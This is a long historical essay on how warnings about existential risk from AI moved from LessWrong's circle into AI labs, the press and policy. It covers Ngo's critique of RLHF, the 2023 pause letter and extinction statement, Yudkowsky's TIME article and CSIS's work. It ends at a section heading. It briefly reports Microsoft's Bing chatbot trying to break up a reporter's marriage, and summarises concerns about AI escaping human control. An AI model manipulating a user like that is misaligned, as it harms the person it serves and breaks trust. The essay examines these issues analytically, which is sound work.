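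This is the strongest first-hand statement by a founder, but it should be read with some caution because Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, by then one of OpenAI's fiercest critics, by saying that Yudkowsky had sped up AGI more than anyone else. Still, the statement is consistent with Altman's earlier writing. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended Bostrom's book in that post, and in a second part he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Muehlhauser, who was still running MIRI, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

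Amodei clearly knew LessWrong's arguments before he founded Anthropic in 2021, but there is less evidence that they led to his interest in AI. He discussed AI risk with Yudkowsky in 2014. Two years later he was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which made the subject more acceptable to mainstream researchers. One of his co-authors, Paul Christiano, had been active on LessWrong since 2010.

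### Did the warnings speed up the race?

In 2011, Legg told his LessWrong interviewer that awareness of AI risk was too low, but that raising it could be "a double edged sword", because companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

Something like this partly happened. Google announced in January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in response, because they feared that Google's lead in AI might grow into a monopoly. In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI staff started Anthropic, a third competitor. People who had heard the warnings were involved at every step. But fearing a monopoly is different from fearing extinction, and Musk and Altman might have wanted a rival to Google even if nobody had written about superintelligence.

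In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026), who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, makes the more serious charge that the researchers who were supposed to make AI safe did much of the work that made it powerful. He calls this "pessimization", meaning producing the opposite of one's stated goal.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Christiano, Amodei and others who worried about alignment developed the method, hoping it would lead to better ways of supervising AI. It also made language models much more pleasant to use. Amodei led OpenAI's work on bigger models, partly on the grounds that safety research needed a model that could discuss human values. Other safety-minded researchers helped to build WebGPT, which looked things up online, because they thought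 access to information would make models more honest. A researcher from that period described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

Staff took the approach with them when they changed employers. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and persuaded colleagues there to take large language models seriously. He then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Hassabis, who had expected the method to fail, later said that a real chatbot needed it.

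Before Ngo wrote, Christiano had defended his work on RLHF by arguing that it wasn't very important to ChatGPT, and that OpenAI could have had much the same success by training a model to imitate good conversations. Ngo countered with one of OpenAI's own tests, in which the people it hired to judge answers preferred a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a model about 135 times larger that had learned by imitation. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, pointed out that the smaller model had probably learned to please those particular judges. Ngo admitted in the comments that this could shrink the smaller model's advantage considerably.

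The two sides also disagree about the overhang argument, which holds that it might be safer to make AI progress early and gradually. If developers stopped improving AI for four years while chips kept getting better, they could use all the new chips at once when they resumed, and AI might go from harmless to dangerous too quickly for anyone to respond. Ngo thinks people used this argument to excuse work they wanted to do anyway. He recalls that Altman made the argument, and that he then learned Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the chip supply that was treated as a limit in the argument.

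One of the argument's defenders replied that Ngo had misread it. Everyone agreed that early work would bring dangerous AI sooner. The supposed benefit was that AI would improve more slowly once it became dangerous, because there would be fewer chips to run it on. Ngo points out that several safety researchers now expect AI to improve itself rapidly through better software alone. The defender answered that even then, having fewer chips would slow it down. But the defender conceded that early successes also attract investment in chips, and the boom after ChatGPT makes this the harder objection to answer.

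Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising highly capable AI, accepted many of Ngo's examples of acceleration but wanted a proper account of the benefits too. He argued that today's models mostly don't cause the damage they could, and that they write out much of their reasoning in words people can monitor, so safety work may have achieved something valuable. Ngo said that nobody could reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. His firmer complaint was that researchers had been too ready to believe arguments that suited their careers.

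The uncertainty he describes also weakens his own case. He shows convincingly that people from the safety community did important work on all three laboratories' chatbots, and he was present for some of it. But any estimate of how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result is a guess. One commenter estimated two to four years at most, without showing a calculation. Google started its own AI research group, Google Brain, in 2011 without any help from Yudkowsky's circle, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017.

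Ngo's inferences about motives are also open to doubt. He first wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how models improve as they grow. He withdrew the claim after readers produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months. Concern about a race sometimes delayed releases. Amodei says Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT and chose not to release it, and Ngo gives the company credit for that.

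A good answer to "somebody else would have done it" is that the other person was often a member of the same community. If safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each kept working because the other two groups would, they could at least have tried to agree to stop. But this criticism is about what researchers did inside companies. There is less evidence that public warnings sped up the race, and it consists mostly of Thiel's investment in DeepMind and Altman's account of how OpenAI began.

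### The press and policymakers before ChatGPT

The press mostly covered existential risk from AI by reporting what famous people thought of it. In October 2014 Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat". Hawking told the BBC in December that it could end the human race, and Bill Gates said in January 2015 that he was concerned too. When Musk repeated his warning to American state governors in July 2017, Mark Zuckerberg responded in a live video that talk of doomsday was "pretty irresponsible". Disputes between billionaires attract coverage, and this coverage spread the claim that AI threatens humanity much further than the reasoning behind it.

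Some coverage was more careful. In January 2015 the blogger Tim Urban explained superintelligence at length on his site *Wait But Why*. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, citing his own survey, wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat. Russell and Dafoe replied in the same magazine that Bostrom's case had never depended on superintelligence being close.

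Etzioni's view was closer to the general mood of the profession. Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google Brain, compared worrying about the problem to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, all played down the danger, although Bengio soon accepted that a few people should study it.

The laboratories did little to correct the impression that the subject was science fiction. One of DeepMind's founders considered AI the greatest risk of the century, but a reporter who called the company in those years might not have learned this. In a reply to Ngo's essay, someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalled that the company told researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as alarmism, explain that people were confusing AI with films like *The Terminator*,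 and turn to benefits for health or the climate. According to this account, middle managers resisted more open discussion, and researchers could speak more freely only after months of internal argument.

American officials noticed the subject but did not treat it as urgent. In June 2016 the White House science office co-sponsored a workshop on the safety and control of AI at Carnegie Mellon University. That August, about two years after the Hawking article, President Obama discussed AI risk with Joi Ito, the head of the MIT Media Lab. In October the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

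### Whether specialists knew first

In 2015 Monmouth University asked Americans how worried they were that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. About 44% said they were very or somewhat worried. Because the question named the threat, the result doesn't show how many people would have thought of it unprompted. One poll also can't separate the effect of Musk and Hawking from that of a century of fiction, including *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot" to English and in which robots wipe out humanity.

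The public had a picture of machines turning on their makers long before LessWrong existed. A small group of specialists was the first to have a reasoned argument that this could happen without malice. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro had set out the argument by 2008, Russell's textbook referred to it in 2009, and newspapers took it up in 2014.

It is much less clear whether AI researchers as a whole became worried before the public did. In 2015 a large minority of Americans told pollsters they were worried, while many of the most respected people in the field thought the worry was a distraction. Those Americans may have had poor reasons for worrying, but they didn't need the profession to change its mind first.

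Most people then heard little more about the subject until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If Ngo is right about who made ChatGPT possible, Yudkowsky's circle may have raised public awareness more by helping to build it than by two decades of warnings.

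## The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training more powerful models for a while. The letter came about four months after ChatGPT appeared and about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The companies ignored the letter's main demand, and the statement contained no specific demand, but both texts probably reached far more people than LessWrong's essays ever had.

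### What the letter asked for

The letter called on every AI laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It said that outsiders should be able to verify the pause, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories couldn't quickly agree. The laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that the laboratories followed them. Other AI research could continue. The letter also called for measures that would take longer, such as new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, watermarks for AI-generated media, and legal liability for harm.

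According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several organisations that work on AI. Everyone else first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign it. The proposed pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have affected only a handful of companies, and the institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It cited the 1970s halt to recombinant DNA experiments as a precedent, which gave scientists time to agree on safety rules, although those scientists were not competing to sell a product.

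The letter asks whether people should automate all jobs, develop minds that might replace humans, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines flood the media with propaganda. It does not use the word "extinction". Its footnotes cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a paper by Ngo, and work on the social harms of language models. People with different worries could therefore find a reason to sign it, as they could with the institute's 2015 letter.

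Bengio, Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari all signed the letter. Headlines usually identified it by Musk, its most famous supporter, as in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters added false names, which according to PC Gamer included Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The institute then began to verify signatures, and its website now shows 31,810.

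### Why people signed it

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of the earliest signatories what they had meant by signing. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 of the signatories. Almost none had seriously expected a pause, and a large majority did not share the more apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he "disagreed with almost every line".

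People signed the pause letter because they thought AI companies were moving too fast and wanted to draw attention to it. Some hoped to reach regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others were more worried about misinformation, job losses or the concentration of power than about extinction.

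Only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec contacted took part, and those with time to explain themselves may have had more reservations than the rest. Even so, the interviews are a good reason not to count every signatory as an expert who feared for humanity's survival. A newspaper reader who saw a thousand names under a warning about "nonhuman minds" could easily have made that mistake.

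### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He explained why in TIME on 29 March, giving a mass audience the argument he had made online for years, without softening it. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He argued that nobody knew how to make such a system care about people, and that a system that did not care could use the atoms in their bodies for something else. Engineers normally learn from failures, but he expected the first serious failure here to kill everyone. He thought that learning to build such a system safely could easily take 30 years.

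He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would track every advanced chip sold and cap the computing power used for training, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

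Many readers took this as a call for violence, and some thought he wanted nuclear strikes. In notes published over the next two days, Yudkowsky replied that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that lawful force by states is different from what people ordinarily mean by violence. He said the nuclear risk he meant was retaliation by the other country, and his wording supports this. He accepted that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them and that attacking a country that hadn't signed would be extraordinary, but he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

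A reporter soon asked about the article at a White House press briefing. Few arguments from LessWrong's circle have reached the centre of government so directly, although the question does not show that officials took the idea seriously.

### Twenty-two words

In the same article, Yudkowsky claimed that many AI researchers expected a catastrophe but that more of them dared to say so in private than in public. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, likewise described the center's statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had kept their worries private, as quoted in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), a report for *The New York Times*.

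David Krueger, the AI professor who had warned LessWrong's members about their overconfidence, suggested a one-sentence statement instead of a letter. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other dangers to whole societies. Hendrycks told Roose that a list of 30 possible measures would have diluted the message. People who disagreed about how AI might cause a disaster, or what to do about it, could all accept the 22-word statement. The blog post *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) noted with approval that Yudkowsky had also signed.

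The center first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, before it circulated inside the laboratories. More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication. The center verified each signature by email or personal contact. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, along with scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders did not sign. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank.

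The signatures on the extinction statement are better evidence of concern about existential risk than those on the pause letter, because anyone who signed would have seen the word "extinction". They don't show how likely the signatories thought extinction was, since someone could reasonably call the risk a global priority whether they put the chance at 1% or 90%.

### Did the coverage become a panic?

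The statement suited newspapers because they could print it in full. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) observed that the preamble, which mentioned a broad range of other urgent risks, was more than twice as long. The preamble was also easier to leave out. Roose remarked that researchers sometimes stopped short of explaining how AI would cause such a disaster. *TIME*'s cover of 12 June read "The End of Humanity".

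Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, argued in Techdirt's *2023*, a review of the year, that the coverage had become a panic in which each outlet tried to outdo the last. She blamed a well-funded campaign and calculated that effective altruist donors had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014. She also quoted people in the movement celebrating, including Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who had declared that fears of extinction had "largely won the public debate".

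The money certainly helped, by paying for the organisations that wrote the statements and for people who could answer reporters' questions. But Weiss-Blatt's own chronology puts the turning point in February 2023, before either statement, when Roose described a disturbing conversation in which Microsoft's new Bing chatbot tried to break up his marriage, a story campaigners didn't have to invent. Weiss-Blatt's evidence shows that donors prepared a movement to use the attention, but it is much weaker evidence that they created it. Whether "panic" is the right word also depends on how great the danger is, which a study of headlines can't determine.

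### The charge that present harms were ignored

The pause letter's footnotes cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models. Its listed authors objected. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, wrote that the letter dealt with "none of the ongoing harms" of AI, such as the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought phrases like "powerful digital minds" made the products sound more capable than they were and distracted from the companies responsible for them. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce, and they wanted the people most affected to have a say.

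The Future of Life Institute replied that the two kinds of concern were compatible and that it had supported the European Union's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI. On hype, it said it might be mistaken in thinking AGI was possible and fairly close, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right.

Gebru and colleagues went too far in saying that the letter addressed "none" of AI's present harms. The letter asked for watermarks on synthetic media, a proposal they themselves welcomed, and said that unelected technology executives should not make decisions of this size. But it did not mention underpaid workers who filter a chatbot's output or artists whose work companies take without permission. The criticism was well founded on those points, and the extinction statement, with only 22 words, left out even more. Experiments can test the separate question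 of whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms.

### Publicity and self-interest

After the May statement, some critics suspected the companies of wanting publicity, because warning that a product might end the world also makes it sound powerful. Others suspected them of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. For example, a costly licence for advanced AI might be a minor expense for OpenAI but more than a start-up could afford. Altman had told the Senate two weeks before the statement that he favoured licences.

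Both charges have good replies. Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and most of the academics had no AI company to promote. Meta could have gained as much from publicity or licences as its rivals, yet its leaders did not sign. Altman had described superhuman AI as a threat to humanity in 2015, before OpenAI existed.

The companies' leaders signed the extinction statement, which committed them to nothing, but few people at the leading laboratories signed the pause letter, which asked for a pause that would have cost the companies money. The Future of Life Institute believed that the companies would welcome a pause but felt unable to stop alone. That is possible, but a chief executive who feared extinction and one who only wanted good publicity would both have had reason to refuse the pause letter in March and sign the statement in May.

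Musk's motives attracted suspicion too. His foundation had given the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, and he started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, so a pause might have helped him catch up with OpenAI. This is little evidence of what motivated the thousands of others who signed. According to Fortune (2023), Andrew Ng thought that only governments could enforce a pause and that having them stop technology they did not understand would be "anti-competitive".

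### What governments did next

The European Parliament left the clearest record of the letter's influence. In April 2023, twelve members working on the AI Act published *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They cited the letter, shared some of its concerns and rejected its "more alarmist statements". They promised rules for foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) and asked the European Commission's president and President Biden to convene a global summit.

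The people negotiating the EU's AI Act knew of the letter. But they wrote that recent advances in AI, and the public's access to them, had prompted them to reconsider their work, so they might have proposed the same rules without the letter. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Fox News that the call for a pause was "unnecessarily alarmist" but treated it as another sign that the subject needed attention. The Act, which Parliament passed in March 2024, includes rules for general-purpose models.

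A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI on 16 May, two weeks before the extinction statement, so the statement can't have prompted it. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), points to ChatGPT as the main cause. Senator Josh Hawley said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". He wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened with a recording of an AI imitation of his own voice and said his biggest nightmare was perhaps the loss of millions of jobs. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump (2023) lists the senators' concerns as intellectual property, disinformation, privacy, and economic and job security, but does not mention extinction.

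The pause letter did have some connection to that hearing. One of the three witnesses, the psychologist Gary Marcus, had signed it, as Fortune pointed out. Blumenthal also entered a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute in the record, where it takes up three pages, compared with more than 1,200 for a report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Senator Cory Booker answered the letter's central demand by saying "There will be no pause," according to CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT*.

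The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the extinction statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was looking at it "very carefully". In June his government announced an international summit on AI safety, held that November at Bletchley Park. The statement may not have prompted the summit, since Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei the week before it came out, and governments rarely plan a summit in a few days. The appointment of Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the pause letter, as chair of Britain's new AI taskforce is a firmer link between the campaign and British policy.

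*The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), by the Future of Life Institute's director, lists what happened in the year after the letter: 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park promising to cooperate on safe AI, Biden issued an executive order on AI, and the European Parliament passed the AI Act. The list is accurate, but the AI Act is the only one of the three for which the people responsible have discussed the letter in a published text. The institute also says the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", which overlooks the coverage of Hawking, Musk and Bostrom nine years earlier.

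### Too soon or too late?

People who had warned about AI for years disagreed about whether this attention was well timed. One researcher feared that the campaign had succeeded too soon. If dangerous AI was still more than ten years away, the public would spend those years seeing useful products and familiar harms such as bias, but no catastrophe. By 2028 the warnings would look silly, and politicians who had repeated them would be embarrassed and harder to persuade just as the danger became serious. The researcher advised campaigners to be open about their uncertainty and to work with critics like Gebru, who would probably seem to have been right in the meantime.

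Others answered that AI would keep improving so visibly that nobody would dismiss the warnings as a false alarm. One sceptic thought years of benefits without disaster might make people complacent instead. So far the first view has held up better. AI has kept improving visibly, and the share of Americans who name it unprompted as a possible cause of extinction has grown.

A LessWrong member made the opposite complaint, that outreach had started too late. In this member's view, the community had expected powerful AI for two decades but had no plans or materials ready when the public wanted to hear about it. Hendrycks disagreed, saying he had expected a surge in interest, had cut back his technical work in 2022 to prepare for it, and had held back a finished paper for months so that it would come out after GPT-4. A researcher at an AI company admitted that the speed of the change had surprised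 him, and said he would otherwise have wanted more ambitious demands ready. Others thought the complaint relied on hindsight, because the community had been tiny and any detailed plan would soon have been out of date.

One supporter of a pause later recalled that members of the community had long considered the idea hopeless, and that the Future of Life Institute would never have published the pause letter if it had listened to them. This is one person's memory, but it fits with Yudkowsky's refusal to sign and with the surprise at how receptive the public was.

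### What became of the demands

No laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, so it may have stayed within the letter's limit for a while without meaning to comply. According to Aguirre, the companies had if anything sped up by March 2024. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), Marcus complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

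Tegmark, the institute's president, nevertheless counted the letter as a partial success. In an interview that AIPressRoom reposted, he said its key goal had been to "mainstream the conversation" so that people felt safe expressing their fears. In March 2023, however, the institute had said its "central hope" was for the companies to pause and coordinate. It also hoped to build political will, and Tallinn said he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known. But Tegmark was judging the letter by the goal it came closest to reaching, and most campaigns would look successful by that standard.

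The institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* goes further than the pause letter. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky demanded in *TIME*. The statement has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

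## CSIS and other Washington think tanks on existential risk

CSIS announced a new AI centre on 3 April 2023, twelve days after the date on the pause letter. According to CSIS (2023), Romesh Wadhwani, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur and CSIS trustee, had committed $5 million to set it up. Institutions rarely arrange a gift of that size in under two weeks, so the letter almost certainly didn't prompt the gift. But the centre opened as politicians were starting to ask what AI might do, and it was well placed to answer them.

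### A centre for officials

The Wadhwani AI Center, as it is now called, studies how AI affects national security, relations between countries, economic competition and global governance. Its researchers talk regularly with officials and the leading AI companies. Existential risk could come under several of those headings, but CSIS doesn't name it when describing the centre's work. *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of research on the subject across CSIS, starts from a "race for AI dominance" that will determine who shapes the global order over the coming century. Many LessWrong members fear that race regardless of who wins.

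The centre's leaders have come from government and industry. Gregory Allen, who led it in its early years, had worked on AI at the Pentagon. CSIS named Aalok Mehta as director in November 2025 (CSIS, 2025). According to his CSIS biography, *Aalok Mehta*, he was OpenAI's US policy lead when it launched ChatGPT and later worked on AI policy at Google. He had also handled the budgets of technology and financial regulators as a congressional aide. He knows both AI companies and the officials who might regulate them, though critics of the industry might want more distance between the two.

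CSIS also receives large donations from arms manufacturers. It lists Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and RTX at $250,000 or more each. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that wants the United States to rely less on military force, calculated that Pentagon contractors gave CSIS $4.1 million between 2019 and 2023. Among the think tanks it tracked, only the Atlantic Council and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) received more. These donors may welcome research that treats AI as a military matter. But CSIS had worked on defence for decades before companies tried to sell language models to the Pentagon, and it would probably have treated AI as a military matter without these donors' money.

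### Schumer's speech

On 21 June 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer presented a plan for AI legislation at CSIS. Thomas Pritzker, CSIS's chair, told the audience that Schumer had chosen CSIS because it was a bipartisan think tank on national security, according to the transcript (CSIS, 2023). Schumer wanted support from both parties and had already formed a group with two Republican senators, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, and a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich.

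Schumer listed AI's dangers as lost jobs, misinformation, new kinds of weapons and "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether". He called his plan the SAFE Innovation Framework. SAFE stood for security, accountability, the foundations of democracy, and explainability, meaning that users can find out why a system gave a particular answer. But he put innovation first, and argued that Congress had to make AI safe partly because a frightened public might otherwise reject it.

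He also promised a series of "AI insight forums", where experts who disagreed would debate one subject at a time in front of senators. He said ordinary hearings, with five minutes of questions from each senator, were too slow for a technology that changed so fast. He listed about nine subjects, including "guarding against doom-day scenarios" and, under another heading, alignment. He did not use the word "extinction". He told people who wanted to turn back from AI that it would advance with or without the United States.

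CSIS seems to have contributed little to the plan. When Allen asked who had helped to write it, Schumer credited his own staff and the hundred or more groups his office had consulted. CSIS may have been one of those groups, but he thanked it only for sponsoring the event. Reporters didn't trace the worry to CSIS either. Good Morning America's *Schumer unveils new AI framework as Congress wades into regulatory space* (2023) quotes the extinction statement in its second paragraph, which the Center for AI Safety had published three weeks earlier.

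A think tank can still affect policy by bringing people together. Pritzker recalled that before the pandemic, CSIS held a small private dinner for Chicago researchers who were trying to build up quantum computing. Schumer came and asked why the work should be done in Chicago. The Department of Energy later made that team one of five national centres. Pritzker described the dinner as a seed that had grown. The order of events is consistent with that account, but a strong team backed by a national laboratory had other ways to win federal money.

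On AI, CSIS has mostly hosted events where officials speak to an audience. Dragoş Tudorache, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, had spoken in the same room about a year before Schumer. Later guests included the head of the European Union's AI Office, the top civil servant in India's technology ministry and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. The guests supply most of the content, but CSIS decides whom to invite and what to ask, which gives it some influence over the subjects officials have to address in public.

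Schumer announced the insight forums at CSIS, but his office and its partners chose the guests. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks* records that he came out of the first forum "exhilarated". The forum on doomsday scenarios met behind closed doors in December 2023, and its guests included Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky founded. Bourgon's attendance is one of the most direct links between LessWrong's circle and the Senate.

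Schumer had told Allen to expect legislation within months. Three years later, CSIS scholars were still asking for a national discussion about regulation.

### Michael Frank's case for starting with extinction

*Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, written in July 2023 by Michael Frank, then a senior fellow at the centre, is the CSIS article that deals most directly with existential risk. It opens with the extinction statement, which came from a campaign that began outside CSIS, and Frank wrote that the statement's signatories had "demanded the attention of leaders around the world".

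Frank thought that Congress should start with the largest danger, existential risk. One of his three reasons was that it had captivated politicians in both parties, whose agreement would break down if Congress started with more divisive questions. As evidence he cited Schumer's bipartisan group and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who had been surprised by how often senators of both parties called for tougher rules at the hearing on 16 May. But West was describing support for disclosure and for guardrails that protect "basic human values", and the senators that day talked mostly about jobs, disinformation and privacy. Frank had good evidence that both parties wanted to regulate AI, but little evidence that they wanted to because they feared extinction.

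He also argued that even a small chance of extinction deserves attention. NASA had been spending $150 million a year to find and track large asteroids, although one is unlikely to hit the Earth soon. The comparison is a good argument for paying researchers to study the danger from AI, but it is less helpful for deciding what to restrict, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chance that AI will escape human control.

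His last reason was that starting with extinction would help prevent over-regulation, an argument that would have surprised many people on LessWrong. He thought Congress could write rules for the most serious harms and leave much of the rest to existing laws, professional norms, the market and the design of the technology. He contrasted this with the EU's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI into levels of risk. In his view, the Act would do little about a catastrophe and would still deprive Europeans of some of AI's benefits.

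Frank admitted that there was "a dearth of mature ideas" for limiting the risk of extinction, and he suggested a few:

- Technical limits for every company's chatbots, like the cap that Microsoft put on the length of conversations with Bing.
- A chief AI safety officer at every AI company above a certain size or level of risk.
- Safety certificates for people who work on the most advanced research, modelled on aerospace standards and on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

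The cap on conversations would do almost nothing to reduce the danger that Bostrom and Yudkowsky described. Microsoft introduced it because Bing's oddest answers tended to come late in long exchanges. A system able to outwit its developers would not need a long conversation with a customer to cause harm. Safety officers and certified staff could be more useful if they had the power to stop a project, but Frank didn't say whether they should have it.

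He also wanted to leave some questions of liability to the courts instead of having Congress settle them in advance. If an algorithm broke into a computer, for example, judges could decide whether its developer or its user was responsible. This approach is sensible for hacking but would be no use after the catastrophe that Yudkowsky feared.

Most of the article's many recommendations have nothing to do with extinction. Frank warned that badly designed rules could protect OpenAI and DeepMind from new competitors, and he complained of a "cacophony of doomsayers" that made it easy to forget AI's benefits. He wanted election regulators to require labels on AI-generated campaign advertisements, and the Commerce Department to keep companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea away from American models. He noted that only five of 41 major federal agencies had written the AI plans that President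 Trump ordered in 2019.

### From rogue AI to misuse

That November, Frank reported on the British summit at Bletchley Park. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* sorts the risks discussed there into four kinds: misuse of AI, mainly by criminals and terrorists; abilities that developers don't expect; "rogue AI"; and harm to society as AI spreads.

Frank's discussion of rogue AI gave CSIS's readers a fair summary of the alignment problem. He reported that two senior researchers at OpenAI, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had admitted that nobody knew how to steer a superintelligent system. They doubted that training with human feedback would still work once models were more capable than the people judging them, but they hoped to have a solution by 2027. Frank wrote that the delegates were calmer, and considered existing systems "relatively easily controlled" and not an existential risk. The delegates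 agreed to draw up a list of decisions that people should never hand over to an AI.

Frank wrote at greater length about misuse and about harm to society. He expected countries to agree easily on preventing biological weapons, since all those at the summit had signed the treaty that bans them. He was less hopeful about cyberattacks. The summit had discussed only criminals and other private groups, while officials in Washington were at least as worried about the Chinese government, whose representatives attended the summit.

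He also took seriously the complaint that the summit had put distant dangers ahead of present ones. At the American embassy in London, Vice-President Kamala Harris had described an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Most of the civil society groups that had come for the summit were not invited to Bletchley Park and met at the British Library instead. Frank thought that policymakers were underestimating the groups' anger. Few people in Washington had probably read much of Gebru's work, but a CSIS commentary presented officials with a similar objection within days of the summit.

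By July 2024, discussion at CSIS had moved further towards the misuse of AI. CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024) is the transcript of Allen's interview with Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, a small government body that tested advanced models and wrote voluntary guidance for their developers. When they spoke, the institute had just published draft guidance on preventing people from using AI to fabricate images of real events, attack computer networks or make chemical and biological weapons.

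Allen brought up the pause letter and asked Kelly what she would say to people who thought safety meant slowing down. Kelly answered that safety drives innovation because it leads people to trust AI and then to use it. Allen agreed, saying that far fewer people would buy an electric car if it had a 10% chance of bursting into flames.

The comparison works for faults that hurt the customer. Drivers have good reason to avoid a car that might catch fire, so carmakers that ignore the danger lose sales. But a disaster that killed everyone would also kill people who had never used AI, and someone choosing between two chatbots has almost no reason to pay extra for a slightly smaller chance of it. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, and it is a common argument for regulation. Kelly herself saw limits to what companies would do unprompted. She said that the government had knowledge of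 weapons and cyberattacks that companies lacked, and that somebody had to choose among the safety standards from laboratories and non-profits.

Kelly also said her head of safety had helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. Allen named him as Paul Christiano and said the government had hired a real leader in the field. Neither mentioned at that point that Christiano was a long-standing LessWrong member. For a Washington audience, his work on that technique was a better recommendation than his forum posts. People from the forum's circle could gain influence in government this way without officials having to form an opinion of the forum.

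### State laws and the podcast

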